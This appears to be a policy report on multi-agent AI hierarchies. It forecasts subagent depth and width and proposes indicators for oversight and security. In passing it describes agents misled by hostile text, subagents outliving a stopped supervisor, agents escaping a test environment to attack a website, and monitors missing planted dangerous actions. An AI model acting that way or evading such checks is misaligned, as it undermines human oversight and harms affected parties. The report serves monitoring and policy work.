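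Agents may keep permissions they no longer need. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends checking permissions continuously and withdrawing them automatically. Withdrawal may not take effect at once if a subagent is disconnected, so *AOS* recommends credentials that expire quickly for high-risk actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that subagents can keep running after someone stops their supervisor, unless the stop signal also reaches them. In OpenClaw, cancelling an orchestrator also cancels the agents below it.

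A valid credential doesn't prove that an action is what the user wanted, because hostile text can mislead an agent into misusing its permissions. *Conflux* (2026) addresses this by checking whether everyone who influenced an action had the authority to request it. If a stranger's email led an agent to attempt a refund, the system would block it because the stranger had no authority to request one, even though the agent had permission to issue it. The system's results don't yet cover delegation, where it would have to trace influence through every handoff.

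## What can be forecast for 2027 and 2028?

At the end of 2027, most hierarchies will probably still have a few subagents in a single layer. The largest publicly documented run may reach about 50,000 agents, up from 10,000 in September 2026. Width should grow faster than depth. These estimates are rough because the history of product limits is short and companies publish little usage data.

### What published forecasts predict

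Most published forecasts are about how capable AI will be or how many agents the world's chips could run, but neither determines how agents will divide a task.

The 2024 post *Counting AGIs* estimates that anywhere from a small number to hundreds of millions of copies of a human-level AI could run at once, depending on how much computing power each copy needs. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) gives a narrower estimate. It projects 2025–2027 shipments of the memory that AI chips need, calculates how many chips that memory would supply, and multiplies by the number of agents each chip could run. With today's most capable models, those agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees.

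An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as an employee on a 40-hour week, so the estimate amounts to about 33 million to 167 million agents. A single run with 100,000 agents would use at most 0.3% of that capacity, so chips shouldn't limit the size of one hierarchy. But the estimate doesn't show whether the agents would work alone, in small teams or in huge ones, and neither does the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Li and Bye warn that demand may not keep up with supply.

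The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach particular levels of ability, and its predictions have been both too early and too late. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was only about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

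The group's more recent forecasts turned out to be too slow. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their forecasts little but felt somewhat more confident (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

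Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. They attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself, which even their most aggressive August model had given less than a 4% chance by November. METR is uncertain about its estimate and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Still, a forecast that changes this much in three months can't support a precise prediction about agent hierarchies two years ahead.

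Even a correct date would not settle how the agents are organised. A laboratory that no longer needed human researchers could run one hierarchy of 100,000 agents or 10,000 separate teams of ten.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that extra agents mainly add speed rather than intelligence, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks quickly. In one example, token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, so each experiment took about 78 times as many tokens. The comparison is imperfect because the experiments may have become more ambitious and some of the tokens went to other work. Naam also acknowledges that experimental data is limited.

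OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't settle whether Naam is right. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the agents needed about 88 hours, but without a comparison run of the same model with 100 agents, it is hard to tell how much the other 9,900 contributed. Even if Naam is right, companies may keep adding agents because they value the speed.

Anthropic considers it plausible that agents will interact more with one another than people do with each other or with agents, before anyone understands how to make those interactions go well. This prediction is hard to score because Anthropic gives no date or way to measure it. The volume of interaction could also rise without wider hierarchies if long-running agents send more messages.

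Epoch AI's August 2025 forecast bears most directly on how agents will be organised. As described earlier, it correctly predicted that developers would train models to coordinate agents, but was too optimistic about how soon fixed rules would disappear. Epoch AI also said that future models might do parallel work internally, which could reduce the number of separate agents even as the amount of parallel work grows.

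### Why a simple trend fails

Moonshot AI's limit for Kimi tripled from 100 subagents on 27 January 2026 to 300 on 20 April, 83 days later. The limit was still 300 on 17 August, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*. If it had kept tripling every 83 days, it would have reached about 1,450 by then.

The forecast for the end of 2027 depends almost entirely on which two dates one uses.

| Dates used | Growth rate | Projected limit at the end of 2027 |
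| :- | :- | :- |
| January and April | Triples every 83 days | About 1.1 million |
| January and August | Triples every 202 days | About 4,600 |
| April and August | None | 300 |

The fastest trend gives an absurd result by the end of 2028. It would allow 140 million subagents for one task, which is close to Li and Bye's upper estimate of how many top-tier agents the new chips could run in total.

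Extrapolating a trend works better for quantities that many separate decisions affect, such as the price of AI. One company sets Kimi's limit and changed it only once in this period, and two values are too few to estimate a growth rate.

Claude Code's default depth is even harder to extrapolate, because it changed direction twice in seven weeks. From 10 June, the default was five for 41 days, then one for three days, then three for the 128 days to 29 November. Anyone extrapolating in June would have predicted rapid growth, and during the three days in July when the default was one, nesting looked like a failed experiment.

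A sensible forecast of the depth limit starts from its current value and considers why a company would change it. Anthropic wanted to prevent runaway hierarchies, and its separate limit on width now does much to prevent them. Anthropic therefore has less reason to lower the depth limit again, but little reason to raise it unless users need more layers.

### Estimates for the end of 2027 and 2028

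The estimates in the table are this report's own judgement. The first number is the central estimate, which is about as likely to be too high as too low. The range in brackets has an 80% chance of containing the true value.

| Quantity | Late 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Default depth in Claude Code | 3 | 3 (1–5) | 3 (1–10) |
| Deepest publicly documented hierarchy in real work | At least 2 | 4 (3–8) | 5 (3–12) |
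| Width of a typical run with subagents | About 2, a guess | 3 (1–8) | 4 (1–15) |
| Width among heavy users | About 10, a guess | 30 (10–130) | 60 (10–600) |
| Largest publicly documented run, in simultaneous agents | About 10,000 | 50,000 (10,000–500,000) | 150,000 (20,000–3 million) |

If one value falls outside its forecast range, others probably will too. A sudden improvement in models could push several values above their ranges, while a serious accident could lead companies to lower their defaults and publish less about their largest runs.

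#### Default depth

Claude Code is the best product to base a forecast on because Anthropic dates its changes. The central estimate stays at three layers because few users seem to need even a second. The lower end of the range allows for Anthropic turning nesting off again, as it did in July. Codex already defaults to one layer, and Anthropic now advises many business customers to combine specialised subagents into one agent.

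The upper end for 2027 is the five layers that Anthropic allowed in June. By 2028, models may manage other agents well enough for a much higher default to be safe. Anthropic could also remove the limit, which would count as above the range.

#### Maximum depth

The table uses the deepest hierarchy that someone describes publicly, with a count of its layers, in a project that wasn't mainly a test of nesting. A forecast of the maximum *permitted* depth would tell us little, because Claude Code already has no stated maximum.

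If each coordinator manages s agents, a hierarchy with n agents in its bottom layer needs about

d = log n / log s

layers, rounded up. For 50,000 agents, that is five layers with ten agents per coordinator, or three with 50. For 150,000 agents, it is six or four. The central estimates fall between these results. They don't go higher because a script could launch many of the agents without any managers.

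The lower end is a depth of three because Claude Code already allows three layers by default, so someone only has to use them all and describe the project. A depth of 12 would probably require a system in which each agent divides its problem and passes the smaller pieces down.

#### Width of a typical run

This is the median peak number of subagents running at once, among runs that start at least one. No one has published the current value, so the estimate of two comes from the low overlap between model calls in ordinary coding sessions.

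Many everyday tasks, such as fixing a single bug, split into only two or three useful parts, however cheap agents become. Moonshot AI's examples show that the number of subagents can depend on how many items a task contains. Kimi used 20 subagents to rewrite a novel in 20 literary styles, and 300 to find the leading creators in 100 YouTube categories.

Better coordination can also reduce the number of agents a job needs. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) compared Cursor's old and new systems and found that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. A company might spend the savings on more agents or keep the money.

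The upper end of the range would require products to start wide runs without being asked. However, companies have recently added instructions that restrict delegation. They could reverse those instructions quickly if models became better at judging when extra agents help.

#### Width among heavy users

A heavy user here means someone at the 95th percentile of people who use subagents, and the estimate is for that person's widest run in a typical week. Ten is a guess based on accounts from autumn 2026, in which people had five to ten agents available but often had fewer working at once.

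Falling prices give some basis for estimating a growth rate. In the earlier budget calculation, after an average year's fall in price, the same budget paid for 13 times as many agents if their jobs stayed the same size, but only 1.3 times as many if each agent used ten times as many tokens. The geometric midpoint is about 4. The central estimate is based on lower growth, threefold by the end of 2027, because some heavy users will choose better models over more agents and some of their work can't be divided among agents. For 2028, it is based on a doubling.

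The upper end for 2027 is 130, or 13 times the starting value. Multiplying that by 4.7, the slower annual rate of decline for older levels of performance, gives about 600 for 2028. The lower end is no growth, which could happen if single agents improve enough to make most delegation unnecessary.

#### The largest documented run

This record can't go down, and a laboratory can break it without changing any product. OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that others might have solved two famous mathematical problems. Its agents reached their Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, so the first agent must have started within about a day of the rumours.

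If all 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours, they did about 100 years of continuous work. At the $3,000 to $13,000 per agent per month estimated for Steinberger's fleet, that would cost roughly $4 million to $16 million. Running 50,000 agents for the same time would cost $18 million to $78 million, which a large laboratory could afford for a famous problem. Half a million agents would cost ten times that at today's prices, but perhaps $14 million to $60 million after a 13-fold fall in prices. OpenAI's costs may be quite different, since it doesn't pay retail prices.

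The largest documented number of agents rose fivefold in about eight months, from Cursor's 2,000 to OpenAI's 10,000. The central estimate for the end of 2027 is 50,000, which is one more fivefold rise. Continuing the trend would give 250,000, but the central estimate is lower because the trend is based on only two companies, which were doing different kinds of work.

Naam's argument about diminishing returns is a reason to expect lower numbers. Secrecy is another, since laboratories may stop publishing agent numbers if doing so would help competitors. But if AI can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, laboratories will have much more work to give to large groups of agents, and 500,000 would be a more reasonable central estimate for the end of 2028 than 150,000.

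### Three ways hierarchies could develop

The same number of agents could be organized in very different structures. There is perhaps a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, wide, shallow trees will account for most of the time agents spend working in groups. The chance is about 15% for deeply nested trees and 25% for networks of persistent agents. These estimates are also judgements, and many systems will combine the structures.

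#### Wide and shallow trees

Wide, shallow trees are already the easiest way to use many agents. They become more likely if scripts keep improving, orchestrators can read more reports at once, and people mainly give agents work with many similar parts.

Moonshot AI describes tasks with up to 300 subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls. At those figures, each subagent would make only about 13 calls on average, and jobs that small rarely need further delegation. If delegation develops this way, the default depth could stay at three, or even fall to one, while the width among heavy users rises into the hundreds.

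#### Deeper nesting

Deeper trees would make sense for jobs that take months and contain parts large enough to need their own managers. They would also need agents that write better instructions, since each extra layer is another place where instructions can go wrong. *My picture of the present in AI* argues that models delegate badly in very large systems because their training doesn't target this well. For example, an agent may guess from limited context and give its subagent overly specific instructions, when the subagent could have worked out a better approach itself.

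Better training could fix this. In a job advertisement, Anthropic called training Claude to work in large groups "a new axis for scaling test time compute", meaning another way to improve results by using more computing power while a model works. This shows that Anthropic is investing in large groups, but not that it expects them to have many layers.

Adding authority doesn't necessarily improve coordination. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups were told to take assignments from an agent designated as CEO, but this made little difference, and all the games were bad. *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* (Tyson, 2026) reports that teams of 50 agents failed after falling into "paralyzing bureaucracy". Neither case isolates the effect of extra layers, but both weaken the assumption that management will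 solve the problems of large teams.

Claude Code's defaults may also limit how well the middle layers delegate. A nested subagent normally runs on the same model as its parent, so if the main agent gives a reviewer a cheap model, the reviewer's subagents use it too. This keeps a deep tree affordable but puts weaker models in charge of delegation. Users can choose a different model for each subagent, and widespread use of stronger models in the middle layers would be a reason to expect deeper trees.

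#### Networks of persistent agents

When agents keep working for weeks, their delegation may no longer form a tree. An agent could take a request from one colleague in the morning, ask another for help in the afternoon, and remember both the next day. We would then learn little about who influences whom by counting layers from the agent that started first.

Some of the features that networks of agents would need already exist. Claude Code subagents can keep notes in a folder that lasts across conversations, and Claude can resume a finished subagent with its full history. Separate sessions can also message one another. Such networks would become more likely if agents gained reliable long-term memory and companies assigned them continuing responsibilities instead of single tasks.

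The fantasy-game experiment suggests that newer models are becoming better at shared work. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 sets of code changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5's agents did substantial work on shared files and still completed a high proportion of their changes. Their games were still bad, so the result is evidence only of better coordination.

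Networks could also cross company boundaries. Epoch AI notes that agents from different laboratories might have competing interests, which would complicate coordination. A company that sets the depth of its own hierarchy still can't control how many other agents a supplier's agent uses.

If networks become common, the depth forecasts in the table could look accurate without capturing most of what changed, because a thousand persistent agents that people started separately would all have a depth of 0.

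### Questions that public documents could settle

Forecasts of typical use may remain impossible to check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) finds that developers document their agents inconsistently, so the questions below rely on particular documents or public announcements. The percentages are judgements made in December 2026.

1. **Will Claude Code's default depth exceed three on 31 December 2027?** Anthropic's documentation for ordinary subagents on that date settles it. Having no limit counts as yes, and a successor counts if Anthropic has renamed the product. The chance is 25%.

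2. **Will Codex's default depth be at least two on 31 December 2027?** OpenAI's documentation settles it. A feature that users must turn on doesn't count. The chance is 35%.

3. **Will Moonshot AI offer more than 1,000 simultaneous subagents for one task by 31 December 2027?** The company must state the number for a product that customers can use, so a research demonstration doesn't count. The chance is 40%.

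4. **Will an organisation report more than 100,000 agents working at the same time on one project by 31 December 2027?** The organisation that ran them must publish the number or confirm it on the record. Agents that ran one after another count only towards the total, and a company's entire customer base is not one project. The chance is 35%.

5. **Will Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub publish a distribution of subagent use by 31 December 2028?** It must cover at least 10,000 sessions from one product, and give the median and the 95th or a higher percentile for either width or the number of subagents per session. The chance is 50%.

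If a document cited in either of the first two questions gives no default, an official changelog or the product's published source code can settle the question. If neither gives one, the question should be void, because a missing number could mean either that there is no limit or that the company no longer documents it.

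## Which leading indicators would give early warning?

The earliest signs of trouble would probably be changes in how people review agents' work and in which permissions subagents receive. The number of agents is easier to find but a much weaker guide. Companies can already measure several of the better indicators from their own logs, but outsiders mostly can't, because vendors don't publish them and the new incident-reporting laws don't require information on how the agents were organised.

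A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to move before the outcome being forecast. To be useful, it has to move early enough for someone to act, and two people measuring it should get the same number. It should also be hard to improve without reducing the risk. A change in it should affect a decision, such as whether to lower the default width or withdraw permission to deploy code.

Few indicators meet all these conditions. Incidents matter most but come late. Anyone can look up a default depth, but it may have little to do with risk. The thresholds in the last column are judgements, because no one has tracked these numbers long enough to know which values precede accidents.

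| Warns of | Indicator | Definition | Data source | Latest value | Cause for concern |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Strained oversight | Agents per supervisor | Agents running at once for each person who makes decisions about them | Company logs, surveys | About 3 sessions among experienced users at Microsoft, not counting subagents | Over 10 while people still approve actions |
| Strained oversight | Escalations per agent-hour | Requests for a human decision, divided by hours of agent work | Permission logs | About 0.03 for permissions at OpenAI with automated review, assuming 100 actions an hour | Falls by half while the miss rate stays the same |
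| Strained oversight | Longest delegation chain without human review | Most handoffs in a row since a person last made a decision | Traces, permission logs | Not published | Over 2 before a change to a live system |
| Strained oversight | Share of handoffs reviewed | Instructions and reports that a person or separate model checks before the recipient uses them | Traces, classifier logs | Not published | Any fall for agents that can change live systems |
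| Strained oversight | Miss rate | Share of planted dangerous actions that reviewers let through | Independent tests | 11% for Claude Code's classifier, 86% for people | Falls more slowly than the number of agents rises |
| Security risk | Share of subagents with narrower permissions | Subagents that start with fewer permissions than their parent | Subagent definitions, launch logs | Not published | Under half, or lower in deeper layers |
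| Security risk | Spread between agents | Share of planted hostile messages between agents that succeed | Independent tests | 31% with safety instructions only, 1.2% with four defences, in older models | Over 1 divided by the number of agents each one contacts |
| Security risk | Incidents involving several agents | Confirmed incidents per quarter to which at least two agents contributed | Incident reports, investigations | At least one large incident in 2026 | 2 or more in a quarter |
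| Growth only | Default depth | Layers of subagents allowed when the user changes no setting | Product documentation | 3 in Claude Code (November 2026), 1 in Codex (June 2026) | None by itself |
| Growth only | Share of tokens spent by subagents | Subagents' tokens divided by all tokens | Vendor telemetry | Not published | None by itself |

### Signs of strained oversight

A fall in escalations can mean that automated review has improved, or that no one is reviewing the actions. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic added a Claude Code setting that denies any action that would otherwise wait for a permission prompt, then lets the agent continue. If a company has 20 agents that each ask for permission three times an hour, the setting cuts requests from 60 an hour to zero. Automatically approving all 60 would also cut requests to zero, but would be much more dangerous.

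Product changes can also lower the escalation rate without any decision by the company using the product. On 9 November, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that "mods", extensions that Claude can write for it, no longer raise permission prompts when they use tools, even if the user has set a rule to ask. Companies should therefore record how each request ended, including those that an automated reviewer approved or a rule blocked, and compare the escalation rate with the miss rate.

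The longest chain of handoffs without human review can grow well before anything goes wrong. In the earlier audit example, two handoffs separated the programmer's last decision from the verifier's creation of a fake account. If the programmer had approved the verifier's command, the count of handoffs would have reset to zero.

A careless click also resets the count, so it helps to know how long people take to decide. Claude Code can record how long each action waited for a permission decision. If most human approvals take under two seconds, the resets are weak evidence of careful review. Some chains also start without anyone approving the plan. Anthropic says Claude Code never shows its workflow approval prompt when it runs non-interactively, for example as part of another program.

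A session in the Code tab of Claude's desktop app can send 20 messages to the user's other sessions before it has to wait for the user to type something. The limit was 10 until 9 November. It doesn't show how many messages sessions usually send, but it's public and easy to track.

The ratio of agents to supervisors is easy to game, because a company can halve it by naming twice as many supervisors. Counting only people who made at least one decision during the run would make this harder. If the ratio passed 10, the company could reduce the number of agents or limit human review to actions that can't be undone.

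### Signs of security risk

The share of subagents with narrower permissions can be misleading too. If all 155 subagents in a three-layer tree lose access to the company calendar but keep the password to the customer database, the share is 100%, yet the database is no safer. Companies should also count how many agents hold each of their most dangerous permissions. If 150 of the 155 can change the database and only five need to, an obvious response is to remove that permission from the other 145.

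Under the condition for self-copying messages described earlier, the threshold for the spread of hostile text in a fully linked team of nine is 12.5%. The 31% in the table is above this threshold and the 1.2% is far below it. A company that measured 20% could get below the threshold by reducing either the success rate or the number of contacts.

Incident counts are too small to show a trend quickly. If serious incidents were independent and normally averaged one a year, the chance of two or more in a given quarter would be about 2.6%, so two would be a reason to look for a common cause. New reporting duties could raise the count without more incidents occurring, so the comparison should count only incidents that would have become public under the old rules.

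### Why the number of agents is a weak indicator

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that can only read code, and another 1,000 that can deploy code to a live service. The two runs look equally risky if we only count agents. Under the assumptions used earlier for automated review, 1,000 agents get about 1.7 harmful actions an hour past the classifier. If we apply that rate to both runs, they differ in how much damage each missed action does.

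| Run | Harmful actions missed per hour | Assumed cost of each | Expected cost per hour |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1,000 read-only agents | 1.7 | $100, to recheck a false finding | $170 |
| 1,000 agents that can deploy code | 1.7 | $50,000, for an outage | $85,000 |
| 20 agents that can deploy code | 0.034 | $50,000, for an outage | $1,700 |

The 20 agents that can deploy code have ten times the expected cost of the 1,000 that can only read, so a company that reviewed its largest runs first would start with the wrong one. But read-only agents can also do harm if they can read secrets and send requests to websites, because hostile text could lead one of them to leak what it reads.

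Default depth and subagents' share of tokens have a similar weakness, because neither depends on permissions or review. They are still useful for deciding when to collect better data. If subagents' share of tokens rose from 10% to 50% in a few months, a company would have good reason to check how many of the subagents' reports anyone reviews.

The subagents' share of tokens also depends on which tokens one counts. Suppose a main agent rereads 1 million cached tokens and writes 50,000, while its subagents reread 9 million and write 50,000. The subagents account for about 90% of all tokens but only half of the output. Their share of cost is a better measure of growth because it weights each kind of token by its price.

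### What vendors' telemetry can show

Companies that use Claude Code can already collect much of the data. As of November 2026, Anthropic lets them export usage data to their own monitoring systems, with tokens and costs split between the main agent, subagents, and auxiliary requests. Since v2.1.310, events from ordinary subagents have also included IDs for the subagent and its parent. If the events list B as agent C's parent and A as B's parent, but list no parent for A, then C is at depth 3.

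The resulting tree can be incomplete or misleading. Team members that run inside the main process have no such identifier. If one agent resumes a subagent that another started, the log lists the agent that resumed it as the parent. A company that limits the number of fields in each permission event may also lose the parent's identifier, because the software drops that field first.

An agent that starts a new Claude Code process from the command line creates another gap, because the new process has its own session ID. If tracing is on, the process can read the parent's trace identifier and join the same trace, which links all the steps that follow from one request. However, Claude Code doesn't pass its export settings to the commands it runs, so the new process needs its own. Tracing is in beta and off by default.

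The same log can also make human review look more common in non-interactive sessions than in interactive ones. Suppose a user permanently approves a command and agents run it 100 times. In an interactive session, the log shows one human decision and 99 automatic ones. In a non-interactive session, it can record all 100 as the user's decisions. A company that combined data from both kinds of session would overstate how often people made decisions.

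This telemetry is not enough for some of the table's indicators, because it doesn't show whether a person read a subagent's report or how the subagent's tools compare with its parent's. To compare tools, a company could use Claude Code's hooks to run a script whenever a subagent starts and log which tools the subagent may use.

Vendors can also change the data they supply. As of v2.1.312, Claude Code no longer sends a separate event that recorded some of its safety checks, and no setting restores it. Any indicator built on that event would have needed a replacement. Records of permission decisions still show that Claude Code refused an action, but not always which check caused the refusal.

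### Tracing standards

Claude Code exports its data through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. A shared standard matters because a company may use agents from several vendors that name the same event differently. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one span (a timed record of a step) for creating an agent and another for calling one.

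Nested spans can show the delegation hierarchy directly. Anthropic places a subagent's spans beneath the step where its parent started it, so the whole chain appears in one trace. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises developers to have the calling agent record the call and to give every agent a distinct name, so that each handoff appears as its own step.

The standard also distinguishes calls to remote agents from calls to agents in the same program. Greptime (2026), a database company, says this distinction became explicit in v1.41. It could help identify where a hierarchy extends outside the company. But if a supplier's agent starts 50 subagents and doesn't share its trace, the customer sees only one remote call.

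The standard is less useful for measuring oversight. Only two fields are mandatory in every record of an agent call, one for the type of operation and one for the AI provider. None of the required or recommended fields covers permissions or human review. A product could therefore follow the standard without recording enough to calculate the share of its subagents with narrower permissions. Adding one field for permissions at launch and another for who or what reviewed a handoff would fix much of this.

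As of April 2026, the conventions still had the status "Development", so field names could change. That makes comparisons over time harder, but it also makes this a good time to propose new fields.

### The AI Agent Index and independent evaluators

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 agents with 45 fields each, but none of the fields records the number of subagents or the depth of delegation, so readers can't use these fields to compare delegation limits across products. Its detailed entry for Claude Code doesn't mention subagents either.

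The Index relies on public information, and its researchers did not test how the agents behave. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields. For 12 of the 30 agents, users get no usage monitoring, or only a notice when they reach a limit. The researchers asked companies to correct their entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

Some of the products with the widest delegation hierarchies may also be among the least documented. Moonshot AI had public information for only one of eight safety fields, which tied for the lowest count. The entry covers an earlier Kimi product rather than Agent Swarm, but it suggests that outsiders can learn more about Kimi's limit of 300 subagents than about its safeguards.

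Fields for default depth, default width, and whether subagents inherit permissions would be easy to add. They should be dated and updated more than once a year. The 2025 edition describes products as of 31 December 2025, and a yearly snapshot would have missed all three changes to Claude Code's default depth in summer 2026.

Independent evaluators are better placed to measure miss rates and the spread of hostile text, because both require tests. They could plant the same dangerous actions in several products and publish how many got through. An evaluator would need about 800 planted actions per product to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 11% from one of 7% at the usual 5% significance level.

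Evaluators can also investigate incidents, as METR and Redwood Research did after the July attack by OpenAI's agents. But they depend on the companies they study for access to logs, and a company may be least willing to share them when the results would be embarrassing.

### What the incident-reporting laws would reveal

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that develop frontier models. Their reporting rules would cover some serious incidents involving several agents, but a report could comply without describing the delegation hierarchy.

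California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and sets up a state channel for reporting critical safety incidents. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), companies will have 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

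The New York reports will be short. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists four items for each report: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. A developer could truthfully report that agents had escaped a test environment and attacked another company's website, without mentioning that hundreds of agents had coordinated.

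The laws also wouldn't cover many warning signs. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators limited some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that result in harm. If 200 agents copied a dangerous shortcut and a person stopped them before they caused harm, the developer might have nothing to report. Reports under these categories are therefore evidence of past failures more than early warnings.

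The laws also focus on model developers, although many hierarchies belong to the developers' customers. Running 1,000 agents on someone else's model would not make a bank a frontier developer. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents in both states, but they rarely have the logs needed to describe a hierarchy.

SB 53 offers a more promising source of early warning about hierarchies inside AI laboratories. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that developers must send the state quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. These assessments could arrive before any harm occurs. If a laboratory planned to let 50,000 agents change its training code, the number of agents and the limits on their permissions would be relevant to such an assessment, though the law doesn't specifically require summaries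 to include them.

Outsiders may never see this information, because the bill text published by the law firm Sidley has developers submit the summaries confidentially and exempts some reports from the state's public-records law. A regulator could still use the information to ask questions or publish combined figures.

Either state could learn much more without collecting complete logs. An incident form could include questions about how many agents were involved, how they were connected, which permissions they shared, and when a person last made a decision. The RAISE Act gives its new office the power to make rules, which might allow New York to add such questions without another law.

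### Privacy and commercial secrecy

Detailed traces can expose customer data, source code, and private conversations. They can also let employers monitor their staff, because they may show who started each session and how long that person spent typing or reading.

Most of the indicators don't need prompt text or tool details, which Claude Code hides in its exports by default. It also replaces the names of custom subagents with "custom". If a company chooses to record which code repository each session used, that record goes only to the company's own monitoring system. Companies could also remove user identifiers, then publish medians and high percentiles for large groups.

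That wouldn't remove every privacy risk. In a team of five, everyone may know who ran 300 agents last week, so companies should leave small groups out of published figures. Reviewers also need the text itself to answer some questions about quality. For example, they have to read what a parent agent wrote to tell whether its subagent received the user's instruction to leave the database alone. Companies could review a small sample internally and publish only the share of instructions that lost something important.

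Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection for AI laboratories. The size of a run can reveal how much computing power a company has, and the company's method of dividing work may be valuable. Attackers could also use details of permissions or missed actions to choose a target.

Companies already disclose some of this when it helps them. Moonshot AI advertises how many subagents Kimi can use, and OpenAI revealed the size of its Navier–Stokes run. Publishing broad ranges some months late would give competitors little more. For example, a company could report "between 1,000 and 10,000 agents, with a person reviewing every deployment", which would be useful to the public without revealing how the orchestrator works.

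Details that would help an attacker should go to regulators or evaluators first. If a test shows that a reviewer misses 30% of attempts to leak passwords, the vendor should have time to fix the reviewer before the evaluator publishes the result. Regulators could set a deadline so that vendors can't cite security to keep the result secret indefinitely.
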